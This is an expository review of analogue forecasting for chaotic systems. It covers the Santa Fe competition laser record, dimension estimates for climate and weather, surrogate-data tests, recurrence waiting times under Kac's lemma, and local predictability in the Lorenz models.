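By the early 1990s there were many forecasting methods, and their inventors had mostly tested them on different data. Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993) report on a competition they ran through the Santa Fe Institute to compare the methods on the same records. One record was the brightness of an infrared ammonia laser. Entrants received 1,000 readings and had to predict the next 100, without being told what the data were.

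The laser's pulses slowly grew stronger, suddenly collapsed, and then began to grow again. The growth was fairly easy to predict, but the collapses were hard because the 1,000 readings contained only two of them.

Wan (1994), in *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines*, describes the competition's most accurate entry, a neural network that predicted each reading from a string of earlier ones. It beat the entries that used nearest neighbours. It scored 0.027 on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0 and forecasting the average value every time scores 1.

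The network had 1,105 adjustable parameters for 1,000 data points, which Wan acknowledged would probably alarm a statistician. When Wan later started the same network from four other points in the laser's record, the score ranged from 0.023 to 0.487, so the winning result was partly luck.

The winning forecast also ended with an analogue. Wan saw that the network's output became unreliable soon after the predicted collapse, so for the last 25 readings he searched the original record for a stretch that had followed a similar collapse and attached it to the forecast. If he had let the network run for all 100 steps, the error score would have been 0.055, about twice that of the forecast he submitted.

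Smith (1993), in *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*, tried the simplest analogue method on the same task. The method found the past delay vector of four readings nearest to the current one, copied the reading that followed it, and repeated the search from the predicted value. Within ten steps the forecast was copying one stretch of the record. It predicted a collapse two pulses too late, but its pulses after that were nearly in step with the real ones.

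Smith also tried a smoother version, which fitted a curve through the 32 nearest neighbours. It followed the growing pulses well but missed the collapse, because most of the 32 neighbours came from ordinary pulses and outweighed the one or two from a collapse. Copying a single neighbour is noisier, but it can reproduce an event that has happened only once before.

Smith also noted that the detector measured the laser's brightness, which is the square of its electric field, so positive and negative fields of the same strength give the same reading. If the laser behaves differently in the two cases, some of the matches may have been false neighbours, and the 1,000 readings hold even fewer examples of each kind of behaviour. Smith left open whether the forecasting methods could tell the two cases apart.

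Smith was also unconvinced that the contest record showed chaos. The laser was clearly nonlinear, but he found at most slight evidence that small differences grew. Much of the success in predicting this record came from its long stretches of regular growth. The complete record is about ten times longer and gives stronger evidence of chaos. Popovich estimated its dimension as 2.01 from 10,093 readings, close to that of Lorenz's equations.

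Analogue methods did better in a later competition, where entrants had to predict 200 readings of a chaotic signal based on an electronic circuit. James McNames won against 16 other entries with a method that matched whole stretches of trajectory instead of single points. His forecast stayed accurate for about 300 readings.

### Counting the dimensions of the climate

Delay vectors also made it possible to estimate the dimension of an attractor from a single record. The standard procedure, which Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published in 1983, is a census of analogues. It begins with delay vectors of some length m. For every pair of vectors, one calculates the distance between them, again leaving out pairs recorded close together in time. Then one counts how many pairs lie within a distance r:

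C(r) = (number of pairs closer than r) / (number of all pairs)

C(r) is the average chance that a state has a match within distance r, so for small r it is proportional to r^D, where D is the *correlation dimension*. D is the slope of a plot of log C(r) against log r at small r.

One then repeats the calculation with longer delay vectors. If the readings are pure noise, each added reading contributes an independent direction, and the slope keeps rising with m. If the readings come from a low-dimensional attractor, the slope levels off once m is large enough, and its value there is the estimate of the dimension.

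Catherine and Grégoire Nicolis applied the procedure to the history of the ice ages in *Is there a climatic attractor?* (1984). The proportions of different forms of oxygen in shells from deep-sea mud depend on how much ice was on land when the shells formed, so a core drilled from the sea floor gives a record of the climate over about a million years. For this record, the slope levelled off at about 3.1. Taken at face value, this result means a model with as few as four variables could describe the ice ages.

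Other low estimates followed quickly. In 1986 the meteorologist Klaus Fraedrich reported a dimension of 4.4 for the climate, based on a core covering 800,000 years, and 3 to 4 for the weather, based on daily observations.

If the weather had only three or four dimensions, as these results suggested, Lorenz's 1969 search of five years of maps should have found excellent analogues, but it found none. Either the low estimates were wrong, or the dimension of one local record is a poor guide to the dimension of the whole atmosphere.

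Grassberger, the co-inventor of the procedure, argued in 1986 that they were wrong. The ice-age analysis had used 500 data points interpolated from only 184 measurements. Interpolation adds no information about the climate, and it makes the record look smoother and so more orderly than it is. Theiler and colleagues recount that Grassberger also obtained a similar dimension from numbers unrelated to the climate. He produced each one by taking a fixed fraction of the previous number and adding a random amount. This process has no low-dimensional attractor, because new randomness enters at every step.

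The physicist David Ruelle made the simpler objection in 1990 that a short record cannot produce a high estimate of the dimension, whatever the true dimension is. Popovich credits the resulting formula to a 1992 paper by Jean-Pierre Eckmann and Ruelle.

To see why, take a record of N points, which contains about N²/2 pairs. Measuring a slope requires a reasonable range of distances, say from the full width of the attractor down to a tenth of it. On an attractor of dimension D, the share of pairs closer than a tenth of the width is about 10^(−D). There has to be at least one such pair, so

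(N²/2) × 10^(−D) ≥ 1

Taking logarithms and ignoring the factor of 2 gives

D ≤ 2 log₁₀ N

With 500 points there are about 125,000 pairs. If the true dimension were 10, the expected number of pairs within a tenth of the width would be about 0.00001, so that end of the plot would be empty. The pairs that do exist cannot support an estimate above 5.4.

| Record | Points | Highest dimension the record can support |
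|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea core, as measured | 184 | 4.5 |
| Deep-sea core, after interpolation | 500 | 5.4 |
| Laser, competition record | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Monthly sunspot numbers | 3,330 | 7.0 |
| Laser, full record | 10,093 | 8.0 |

The ice-age estimate of 3.1 is below the formula's ceiling for that record, so the formula alone does not refute it. But the formula makes the estimate much less informative, because with a few hundred points, a climate of 5 dimensions and one of 500 would both have produced a small number.

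An estimate below the ceiling can also be wrong. Popovich ran one fixed procedure, with delay vectors of 16 readings, on random noise. It returned a dimension of about 8 for every record length from 1,000 to 16,000 points. A careful reader would reject that result at 1,000 points, where the ceiling is 6, but it would pass the check at 16,000 points, where the ceiling is 8.4.

Random processes with memory are even more misleading, because they produce low estimates. *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* (Provenzale, Smith and colleagues, 1992) discusses several that give finite dimensions. A random walk is the simplest case to work out. After n steps it has typically moved a distance proportional to √n, so the number of its points within a distance r grows like r². The same is true of points on a surface, so the procedure returns a dimension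 near 2 however long the delay vectors are. Popovich's own procedure gave 1.4 for noise of this kind.

Lorenz answered the claims in 1991, in *Dimension of weather and climate attractors*, and was less dismissive than Grassberger. He suggested that the atmosphere may consist of many parts that influence each other only weakly. A variable that depends mainly on one of these parts can then give a low estimate of the dimension even though the whole system's dimension is very high, and different variables can give different estimates.

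Fraedrich (2007) later took a similar view in *Forecasting*, giving a dimension of about 7 for local weather variables and saying that this does not imply a low-dimensional global atmosphere. The number describes the weather as seen from one station. Estimating the dimension of the whole atmosphere would require many independent stations, separated by roughly the width of a large weather system.

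Even the estimate of 7 is somewhat uncertain. One of Fraedrich's examples is daily air pressure over 14 winters, which gives about 1,300 to 2,500 readings if a winter is three to six months long. The ceiling for a record of that length is between 6.2 and 6.8, so an estimate of 7 would be about as high as the method can go, and the true value could be much higher.

If Lorenz was right, the prospects for analogues depend on what one wants to forecast. A match for the whole hemisphere would remain out of reach, but a match for one loosely connected part might not be. (How long a record each would require is a separate calculation.)

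### Comparing a record with randomised copies

Grassberger's imitation of the climate record suggests a general test. Before claiming that a record comes from low-dimensional chaos, one can check whether random data with the same simple properties gives the same result. Theiler and colleagues turned this check into a standard method, which they called the method of surrogate data.

Any record can be written as a sum of regular waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a strength, and it also has a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. The test makes copies of the record in four steps:

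1. Split the record into its waves with a Fourier transform.
2. Keep the strength of each wave.
3. Replace each phase with a random one.
4. Add the waves together again.

A copy has the same mean and variance as the original, and the same correlation between each reading and the ones before it. It loses any structure that depended on how the waves lined up, including that of a chaotic attractor.

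One then calculates some quantity Q, such as the correlation dimension or the error of a nearest-neighbour forecast, for the original and for each copy. The result is the distance between the original and the average copy, measured in standard deviations of the copies:

S = |Q(original) − mean of Q(copies)| / standard deviation of Q(copies)

If the copies have an average dimension of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the original has a dimension of 4.0, then S is 10, or "ten sigmas". A result of two sigmas would be weak evidence.

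The values in these copies always follow a bell curve, but the values in many real records don't. Sunspot numbers, for instance, are never negative and stay close to zero for years at a time. A test that separates such a record from its copies could be detecting only this difference in distribution. Theiler and colleagues therefore made a second kind of copy. They replaced the readings with numbers drawn from a bell curve and arranged in the same rank order, randomised the phases, and then put the original readings back according to rank. The resulting copy contains the original values in a new order, with roughly the original correlations.

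The convection data passed the stricter test easily, differing from their copies by about fifteen sigmas in dimension and forty in forecast error. Of two recordings of electrical activity from one resting person's scalp, one was indistinguishable from its copies. The other differed by eight sigmas in the dimension test, but its estimated dimension kept rising with longer delay vectors, much as the copies' did. The second recording was therefore nonlinear but showed no sign of a low-dimensional attractor.

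Sunspots are the most disputed case. Their number rises and falls in a cycle of about 11 years, with irregular peaks, and several researchers had reported a low-dimensional attractor behind the cycle. Theiler and colleagues found that the sunspot record differed clearly from copies of the first kind. Against the stricter copies, the dimension differed by only about one sigma, which is not significant, but the forecast error still differed by about five sigmas.

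The sunspot record is therefore not evidence for a low-dimensional attractor, though it isn't simply random noise either. It probably differs from the randomised copies because sunspot numbers rise faster than they fall. The copies are statistically the same forwards and backwards, and a forecasting method can exploit this difference. Theiler and colleagues also said that their copies could not represent a regular cycle disturbed by noise, which is an obvious possible explanation for the sunspot record.

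Popovich applied a similar test with analogue forecasts, dividing the forecast error on randomised copies by the error on the original. A ratio of 1 means analogues do no better on the real record than on its copies. Popovich required a ratio above 2 before taking an estimated dimension seriously.

| Record | Estimated dimension | Error on copies ÷ error on original |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz's 1963 system | 1.7 | 17.3 |
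| Laser, full record | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Monthly sunspot numbers | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Noise resembling a random walk | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Pure noise | 8 | 1.0 |

The forecast ratios separate the two chaotic systems from the sunspots and the random walk, but the estimated dimensions don't. The ratio of 1.2 for sunspots is also consistent with the five sigmas of Theiler and colleagues. The sigmas measure how unlikely the difference is to be due to chance and the ratio measures its size, so the sunspot difference is real but small.

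Analogues have to be used differently for a record like this. If a process is partly random, the average of many successors soon settles at the long-term mean, which is accurate on average but looks nothing like the real record. Paparella, Provenzale and colleagues (1997), in *Local random analogue prediction of nonlinear processes*, instead picked one of the nearest neighbours at random, favouring the closer ones, and repeated this at each step. They tested the method on 4,096 values from a random model of the sunspot cycle, using delay vectors of four values and three neighbours. The artificial record had a similar range and similar fluctuations, but its 11-year cycle was less sharply defined than the original model's. A record made this way cannot be used to predict when the next peak will come, but it gives a fair idea of how large and irregular the peaks are likely to be.

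## How long one must wait for a close analogue

A library can hold a close match for today's state only if the system has been near that state before. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that if a system's motion stays within a bounded region and preserves volume in state space, as with gas molecules in a closed box, almost every trajectory returns infinitely often, as close as one likes, to its starting point. Cecconi and colleagues point out that the theorem extends to systems with friction, provided that they start on the attractor. If the climate stayed fixed, the weather would therefore repeat itself to any chosen accuracy.

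Poincaré did not say how long a state takes to recur. This mattered to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who had explained why a gas spreads out and never gathers in one place again. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo objected that, if every state recurs, the gas must one day return to the corner it started in. Boltzmann answered that the wait is "so long that there is no possibility of ever observing it".

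Even ten molecules would rarely all return close to their starting positions. It takes 30 numbers to give their positions, three for each molecule. If each number independently has one chance in ten of being close to its starting value, all 30 are close at one moment in 10³⁰.

### From the chance of a match to the length of the record

The mathematician Mark Kac worked out the average wait in 1947, and Cecconi and colleagues sketch a short derivation. Watch a system for T steps, and suppose that it spends n of them in some small region of its state space. The average gap between visits is then T/n. The share of time it spends in the region is n/T, and over a long run this share settles at the probability p of finding the system there. So

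mean wait = 1/p

A system that spends one percent of its time in a region returns to it every 100 steps on average. This result, *Kac's lemma*, requires the system's long-run averages to be the same from any typical starting state, but it does not require chaos.

To find p, divide an attractor of width L and dimension D into cells of width e. There are about (L/e)^D of them. If the system spends similar amounts of time in each cell, the chance of finding it in the present one is (e/L)^D. The library has to be at least about as long as the mean wait, so the number of states it needs is

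M ≈ (L/e)^D

| Dimension | States needed for a match within 1/10 of the width | Within 1/20 | How much closer the best match gets if the record doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 21% |
| 6.6 | 4 million | 390 million | 10% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 7% |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ | 3% |

The last column comes from inverting the formula. The distance to the best match shrinks like M^(−1/D), the rule that Farmer and Sidorowich used for their forecast errors. At dimension 20, halving the distance requires a record about a million times as long. Collecting more data is therefore sensible for the case in the top row of the table but hopeless for the one in the bottom row.

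M is the number of independent states in the library. Two weather maps an hour apart are nearly identical, so hourly maps do not provide 24 times as many independent states as daily ones. Platzer and colleagues suggest dividing the number of records by the time the system takes to reach an independent state, measured in sampling intervals.

The wait is also only an average. If the states are independent, a library of the average length still has a 37 percent chance of containing no match, which falls to 5 percent at three times that length. Real waits can vary more than this. Platzer and colleagues credit Catherine Nicolis with showing in 1998 that they vary widely around the mean and differ greatly between parts of the attractor.

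Waits in simulations also tend to grow more slowly than the formula implies, as Popovich found for the 1963 system. One cause is that a run cannot record a wait longer than itself, so the average leaves out the longest waits.

The other cause is the sampling interval. If readings are frequent enough that several fall within a single pass through the neighbourhood, they count as one visit. The number of separate visits then falls only as fast as e^(D−1), so in the 1963 system halving the distance would only about double the wait. Popovich saw this clearly in the Rössler system, another three-variable chaotic system, which circles its attractor very regularly. The waits grew like e^(−0.71) at the original sampling rate and like e^(−1.28) when he kept every fourth reading.

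A forecaster needs a match for today's state. Finding any two similar states is much easier, because a record of M states contains about M²/2 pairs. At dimension 20, a record of some 14 billion states should contain one pair that agrees within a tenth, but finding a match for a given day takes 10²⁰ states. A striking pair of old weather maps is therefore little evidence that tomorrow's map will have a match.

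### Ten to the thirtieth years

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool applied this kind of reasoning to the atmosphere, relating the length of the library to the distance to the best match and the number of independent variables in a weather pattern. As Popovich recounts, van den Dool estimated that finding a match over the whole Northern Hemisphere to within observational error would take a library of about 10³⁰ years, roughly 10²⁰ times the age of the universe.

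The number of independent variables is far smaller than the number of points on the map, because values at neighbouring points rise and fall together. Van den Dool (2007), in *Empirical Methods in Short-Term Climate Prediction*, treats the atmosphere's variability as the sum of N independent processes of equal size. N serves as the exponent in the same way as the dimension of the attractor, but differs from it because N depends on how much each pattern contributes to the total variation.

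His book also describes the closest match on record for so large an area. In late July 1999, the 500-millibar flow over the Southern Hemisphere outside the tropics grew increasingly similar to the flow of May 1977. When the two were most alike, nearly every high and low on one map had a counterpart on the other, and the correlation between them was 0.81. The heights still differed by 71.6 metres on average, while the observational error was less than 10 metres.

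With these numbers one can roughly rebuild the estimate of 10³⁰ years. If the highs and lows on the two maps were equally strong, a difference of 71.6 metres at a correlation of 0.81 means that heights typically depart from the seasonal norm by 116 metres, and that two unrelated maps differ by 164 metres. The best match ever seen therefore differed by a little less than half as much as unrelated maps do. The chance that a single pattern with this much variation agrees within 10 metres on two occasions is about 1 in 20.6, and the chance that N such patterns all agree is 1 in 20.6^N.

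If only maps within 30 days of the same calendar date count, and maps four days apart are independent, each year adds 15 candidates to the library. A wait of 10³⁰ years then corresponds to N = 24, a plausible value for a hemisphere.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to N. With 20 patterns the wait would be about 10²⁵ years, and with 30 it would be about 10³⁸ years. The figure of 10³⁰ years is therefore only rough, but the wait is impractically long for any plausible N.

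With very few patterns, the wait becomes short. By the same calculation, matching two patterns takes about 420 candidates, or 28 years of records, and matching three takes nearly 600 years. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology gives a similar limit, describing matches within observational error as unlikely unless one studies a single variable within a radius of at most 1,000 kilometres, or otherwise cuts the number of independent variables to three or fewer.

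A forecaster might accept a much cruder match, say within a third of the width. For a hemisphere with 24 patterns, such a match takes 3²⁴ states, or 19 billion years at 15 a year. For the weather at one station, with Fraedrich's estimated dimension of about 7, it takes 3⁷, which is about 2,200 states or 150 years, slightly longer than most records. A match within a tenth at the same station would take 700,000 years.

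Even El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, has too few past cases to provide close analogues. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, a Climate.gov article, discusses a forecast from the six past cases most like the current one (ENSO is the scientific name for El Niño and its opposite phase). The six cases spread widely, and according to the article, a more sophisticated selection would have spread almost as much because no closer cases were available.

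### Is the obstacle dimension or chaos?

People often blame chaos when forecasts fail. Cecconi and colleagues argue that, for forecasts from past data alone, the more basic obstacle is dimension. They tested the formula on a model that Lorenz introduced in 1996, a ring of N variables that stand for some weather quantity at N points around a circle of latitude:

dXₙ/dt = Xₙ₋₁(Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ₋₂) − Xₙ + F

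The product term moves energy around the ring, −Xₙ acts as friction, and F is a constant external force. With F = 5, they ran one ring of 20 variables and one of 21. They picked 1,000 states from each, compared every one with up to 10 million others, and counted how many lay within each distance of it.

Both rings are chaotic, but the chance of a match fell like e^6.6 in the ring of 20 and like e^3.1 in the ring of 21, so the larger system had less than half the dimension of the smaller one. The difference of 3.5 in the exponent makes a match within a hundredth of the width about 10 million times rarer in the ring of 20. The dimension normally rises with the number of variables, but Cecconi and colleagues chose these settings to show that the wait depends on the effective dimension, which cannot be found by counting variables.

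The closest matches were 0.01 percent of the attractor's width apart in the ring of 21 and about 1 percent in the ring of 20. For the 10 billion comparisons made in each case, the formula predicts 0.06 percent and 3 percent, so the actual matches were several times closer than expected. This is because the formula leaves out a constant. States rarely lie a full attractor's width apart, and as the required distance shrinks, the chance of a match falls slowly at first, then settles into the steep decline the formula describes.

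The formula omits a constant that can change the answer by orders of magnitude. For a match within one percent at dimension 6.6, it gives about 10¹³ states, whereas *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) puts the requirement for the same ring at a billion or more. The formula is more reliable for comparing systems, or for estimating what a longer record would add, than for calculating the exact size of the library needed.

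The regular chain of oscillators that Cecconi and colleagues describe shows that the wait does not depend on chaos, which a comparison of two chaotic systems cannot show. Each oscillator keeps its amplitude forever, so only its phase needs to match, and the exponent in the formula is the number of oscillators. With 20 oscillators, all the phases match to within a tenth of a cycle once in 10²⁰ independent observations. The mismatch between two similar states never grows, so any analogue one did find would stay close forever.

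The same formula gives an estimate for Richardson's example of the planets. Suppose an astronomer wants a past night when all eight planets, including the Earth, were within 10 degrees of their present places in their orbits. Each planet meets this condition one eighteenth of the time. If the planets' positions are independent, all eight meet it on one day in 18⁸, or about once in 30 million years.

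Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* that chaos is the main limit on forecasting once the equations are known. A forecaster who has the equations starts from today's measured state and does not need to wait for an analogue. Measuring that state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by (ln 10)/λ, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, whatever the dimension D. Without the equations, the same gain requires an analogue ten times closer, and so a library 10^D times longer.

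Putting the two formulas together shows how chaos and dimension combine. The best match in a library of M states lies at a distance of about L·M^(−1/D). An error of that size reaches the largest acceptable error, A, after a time

T = (1/λ) × [(ln M)/D + ln(A/L)]

Doubling the library therefore extends the forecast range by (ln 2)/(λD), the doubling time of small errors divided by the dimension. This is 0.37 time units for the 1963 system, and three hours for weather with an error-doubling time of 2.5 days and 20 independent variables. The formula assumes small errors, and hemispheric matches are nowhere near close enough for that, so three hours is only a rough estimate.

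For the 1963 system, the formula gives a range of 2.1 time units with 10,000 stored states, an acceptable error of 0.4 standard deviations and an attractor about five standard deviations wide. This is quite close to the 1.8 that Schötz, White and colleagues measured in their test of the plain analogue method.

Chaos adds to the difficulty caused by dimension. Extending the forecast range by one time unit requires a library e^(λD) times longer, or 6.5 times longer for Lorenz's 1963 system, so the required length grows faster with range in systems of high dimension. Even without chaos, a forecaster would need (L/A)^D states before making any forecast, which is already too many at dimension 20.

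### Whether other methods escape

Cecconi and colleagues argue that the same difficulty affects every method that relies on how often states recur, if the forecaster knows nothing of the underlying laws. Estimating the dimension, D, also depends on recurrence. Leonard Smith proposed in 1988 that a reliable estimate needs about 42^D points, which is 130 million for a dimension of 5 and more than 5 billion for 6. The climate studies of the 1980s had a few hundred points.

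Hosni and Vulpiani used the argument to dispute a 2008 claim in *Wired* magazine that the abundance of data had made the scientific method obsolete. They reasoned that in a system of dimension 10 or more, one would in practice never see a state recur to within even five percent. For dimension 10, the table above gives 10 trillion states, or 28 billion years of daily records.

The obvious way out is to learn a rule from the data and then apply the rule to states that the record does not contain. In the worst case this is no easier. Cecconi and colleagues cite a proof from 2012 that recovering the equations of motion from data is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But many real systems are far from the worst case. Baldovin and colleagues describe a type of neural network called a reservoir computer, in which training adjusts only the output connections.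 Edward Ott's group used such networks to predict chaotic systems of high dimension that extend through space, and for very large systems researchers gave separate networks different parts of the system. No single network then had to learn the state of the whole. (Machine-learned weather models have since taken the idea of learned rules much further.)

Popovich compared waiting for an analogue with running an *observer*, a fitted linear model that corrects its estimate of the hidden state with every new reading. For the 1963 system, each tenfold improvement in accuracy multiplies the theoretical wait for an analogue by 112, but adds only about 18 steps for the observer. The comparison is inexact because an analogue's accuracy is its distance from the present state, while the observer's is how well it has settled on the right size of correction. The observer also only gives a faster estimate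 of the present state, and chaos still limits the forecast from there.

### Systems where only the large features matter

The wait is much shorter if most of the variables are small and the forecaster does not care about them. Cecconi and colleagues showed this with a second version of Lorenz's 1996 model, which has five large, slow variables and ten small, fast ones attached to each, 55 in all. The slow variables stand for the large weather systems seen on a weather map, and the fast ones stand for convection, the rising and sinking of air that produces showers and thunderstorms. The fast variables moved 10 times faster than the slow ones and were 20, 50 and 100 times smaller in three runs.

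In one test with 10 million stored states, the search compared all the variables at once, without identifying which were slow. The dimension was about 10 for very close matches, but only about 3 for distances larger than the size of the fast variables. Two states can differ completely in their fast variables and still be within a tenth of each other, because those variables are too small to add much to the distance.

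By the formula, a match within a tenth then takes about 1,000 states instead of 10 billion. Once the match must be closer than the typical size of the fast variables' variations, each halving of the distance multiplies the length of record needed by about 1,000 instead of 8.

Mediocre analogues also stay useful for longer in a system with fast small variables and slow large ones. Errors grow fastest in the small variables, where they soon reach their maximum. Cecconi and colleagues expect errors in the slow variables to grow at about a tenth of the full Lyapunov exponent, in line with the tenfold difference in speed. But ignoring the small features is not enough when the large ones are themselves numerous. Lorenz's hemispheric maps left out thunderstorms, and he still found no good match.

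The small variables cannot simply be forgotten either. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, added random disturbances to the 1963 system to represent small motions that nobody measures. They then compared three sets of 50 forecasts:

- The analogue forecasts started from the 50 nearest past states, and each had its own disturbances.
- A second set started from exactly the right state, but each forecast had different random disturbances.
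- A third set started from the 50 analogues, but with the same disturbances as the real trajectory.

In one example, 0.1 time units ahead (treated as seven or eight hours of weather), the analogue forecasts had spread about as widely as the forecasts from the exact state. The third set stayed closer together and close to the true outcome. By then, the unmeasured disturbances mattered more than the imperfect match. On average over the attractor, the spread of the analogue forecasts also grew much like that of the forecasts from the exact state, except at the shortest ranges, where the imperfect match still dominated. A longer library would have improved those first few hours but done little for the rest, because the analogues were partly false neighbours, similar in the measured variables but not in the unmeasured ones.

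Tides are the best practical example of a system in which only a few variables matter. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the equations for tides, but solving them for a real harbour requires detailed knowledge of the boundary conditions. Cecconi and colleagues wrote in 2012 that even powerful computers could not use the equations directly. Yet tide tables based on past records already worked well in the first half of the nineteenth century.

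Lord Kelvin and George Darwin later showed that adding together 10 or 20 regular waves predicts the water level well. The motions of the Moon and Sun determine the frequency of each wave, and past readings at the harbour determine its size and timing. Kelvin and Darwin built a machine of gears and pulleys to add the waves, and such machines were used until digital computers replaced them in the second half of the twentieth century.

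A complete description of the water in a harbour would have an enormous dimension because it would include every small eddy. Cecconi and colleagues report that studies of the water level alone have put the effective dimension between 3 and 4. A match within a tenth would then take 1,000 to 10,000 states, or between six weeks and 14 months of hourly readings. In practice it would take somewhat more, because successive hours are not independent. Cecconi and colleagues also give a Lyapunov exponent of around 5 per day, so a small error doubles in a little over three hours, and forecasts a few hours ahead are feasible.

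The estimate of 3 to 4 may be unreliable, since estimates of this kind have been wrong before and the tide combines a few regular cycles with irregular effects of the weather. The classical method of tide prediction also isn't purely forecasting from the past, because it takes the frequencies from astronomy and uses past readings only to determine a few dozen numbers for each harbour.

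## Why some states are easier to predict than others

The formulas for waiting time and forecast range use two numbers, the dimension of the system's attractor and its Lyapunov exponent. Both are averages over all the states the system visits, but each forecast starts from a single state. A close analogue of that state may be much easier to find than average, or the forecast from it may go wrong much sooner.

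### Two places in the 1963 system

In Lorenz's 1963 system, small differences between states grow at an average rate of 0.906 per time unit, but the rate varies from state to state. Near the centre of either wing it is 0.094, so a small difference takes more than seven units to double and grows by about 6 percent in one turn around the centre. Near the origin, where the fluid is at rest, the rate is 11.8 and a small difference doubles in 0.06 units. The system comes closest to the origin when it passes down between the wings, before it turns towards one or the other.

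Suppose the present state lies between the wings, near X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 15, and the library holds two analogues, (0.2, 0.3, 15) and (−0.2, −0.3, 15), which are only 0.7 apart. Half a time unit later, the first has moved to about (13, 22, 21). Because the equations are symmetric, the second has moved to the mirror image, (−13, −22, 21), on the opposite wing and 52 units away.

The average of these successors is (0, 0, 21), which represents a layer of fluid with no circulation. The system comes near such states only briefly, as it crosses between the wings, and neither analogue led to one. A useful forecast would give both outcomes, with odds based on how many analogues went each way. By contrast, two states 0.7 apart near the centre of a wing would still be less than 0.8 apart after a full turn, and their average would be a good forecast.

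In *Time-lagged recurrence* (2025), Dong, Faranda and colleagues measured this contrast across the whole attractor. For each state in a run of 100,000, they took the closest one percent of the other states, followed them forward, and calculated what share were still among the closest one percent to the original state's new position. At the shortest ranges, the share was high for most states. After one or two Lyapunov times, the most common share was about 0.2, some twenty times what chance would give. The calculation requires the original state's later path, so a forecaster can't use it directly to judge how predictable today's state is.

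A forecaster can estimate the growth rate near an analogue from the record alone. Guégan and Leroux (2008), in *Local Lyapunov exponents*, compared the distance between an analogue and its own nearest neighbour with the distance between their successors one step later. In 1,000 forecasts of the 1963 system, the rate averaged 0.19 per step but ranged from −1.4 to 1.5. It was negative in about a third of them, meaning the two states moved closer together.

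Guégan and Leroux then used the rate to correct the forecast. They multiplied the distance between the present state and its analogue by the growth factor to estimate the distance between the two states' successors. In a delay vector, every reading of the next state except the newest is already known, so only two values of the newest reading fit that distance, one above and one below the newest reading in the analogue's successor. They chose the value that continued most nearly in the direction the analogue had taken. This was the better choice 94 percent of the time and cut the average error from 0.055 to 0.039.

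The uncorrected errors were no larger where differences grew fast. They averaged about 0.03 at growth rates above 0.7 and about 0.06 at rates between −0.5 and −0.1. Over a single step, the distance to the analogue, which also varies from place to place, probably matters more than the growth rate.

### How close the best analogues are

Kac's lemma gives only the mean wait for a match, and individual waits vary widely around it. Catherine Nicolis found that the mean also differs between parts of the attractor, so a library long enough for one state can be much too short for another.

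The *local dimension*, d, describes how quickly past states thin out around one particular state. Let r₁, r₂, …, r_K be the distances to the K best analogues, in increasing order. A common estimate is

d = 1 / (average of ln(r_K / r_k))

If the analogues all lie at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and d is large. If some lie much closer than others, d is small.

Faranda, Messori and Yiou (2017), in *Dynamical proxies of North Atlantic predictability and extremes*, calculated d at about 75,000 points on the 1963 attractor. The average was 2.06, the usual value for the whole system. The lowest values were at the centres of the wings. The highest were in the outer wings, which the system seldom visits, and in the region between the wings, where trajectories separate most.

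Platzer and colleagues worked out how the distance to the k-th best analogue depends on d and on L, the number of independent states in the library:

r_k ≈ ρ · (k/L)^(1/d)

The factor ρ accounts for how often the system visits each region. With 10,000 states and the same ρ, the best analogue is 4.6 times farther away where the local dimension d is 3 than where it is 2. The local dimension is close to 2 on most of the 1963 attractor and rises to about 3 where the wings meet, so good analogues are harder to find in the same region where successors split.

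Platzer and colleagues applied the formula to hourly winds off the coast of Brittany from 2015 to 2019, at 8,190 points on a map. The local dimension averaged 16. It was mostly between 7 and 19, but sometimes exceeded 25. Five years of hourly maps contain 1,500 to 3,000 independent states by their estimate, and ρ was typically between 0.4 and 0.7 of the distance between two maps picked at random. With 2,000 states and a ρ of 0.55, the formula gives these distances, again as a share of the distance between two random maps:

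| Local dimension of the present state | Best analogue | Fortieth-best analogue |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The best analogue is about twice as close on days that are easy to predict as on days that are hard to predict. On the hard days, it is only slightly closer than the fortieth-best analogue.

Platzer and colleagues also tested how many analogues to use. They ran Lorenz's 1996 ring model with 12 variables (dimension about 8) and with 20 variables (dimension about 12), adding a little noise to the library. To make the best analogues about equally close in both systems, they gave the larger ring a library with 100 times as many states. At short range, five analogues gave the worst forecasts in both systems because they were too few to average out the noise. Any number from 15 to 75 did about equally well in the larger ring, but in the smaller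 one 50 or 75 did worse than 25.

### Three ways to use the successors

Platzer and colleagues derived the error of each of the three standard forecasts: the average of the successors, the present state plus the average change, and the linear regression. The main ideas are visible with a single variable. Let m be the amount by which the average analogue differs from the present state, and let J be the factor by which the dynamics multiply a small difference over the forecast period. Then, for small differences,

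error of the averaged successors = J · m

error after adding the average change = (J − 1) · m

The regression estimates J from the analogues themselves and so removes this error, leaving only smaller terms that depend on the square of the distances. Take m = 0.1:

| What happens to a small difference | J | Average the successors | Add the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, at very short range | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
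| It triples | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| It shrinks to a fifth | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| It changes sign | −1 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

Adding the change is more accurate whenever J is greater than one half. It can also predict values outside the range of the library. This is useful when the present state is unusual, but it can produce impossible forecasts at longer range.

With several variables, J becomes a table of numbers showing how each variable affects each of the others, and the regression needs more analogues than there are variables. Platzer and colleagues tried it on a ring of eight variables with nine analogues, barely enough. In one example, the estimated table had a typical error of 2.66, which made it useless. Fitting only the main directions in which the analogues differed reduced the error to 0.19. Forecasting each variable from itself and its four nearest neighbours on the ring reduced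 it to 0.095.

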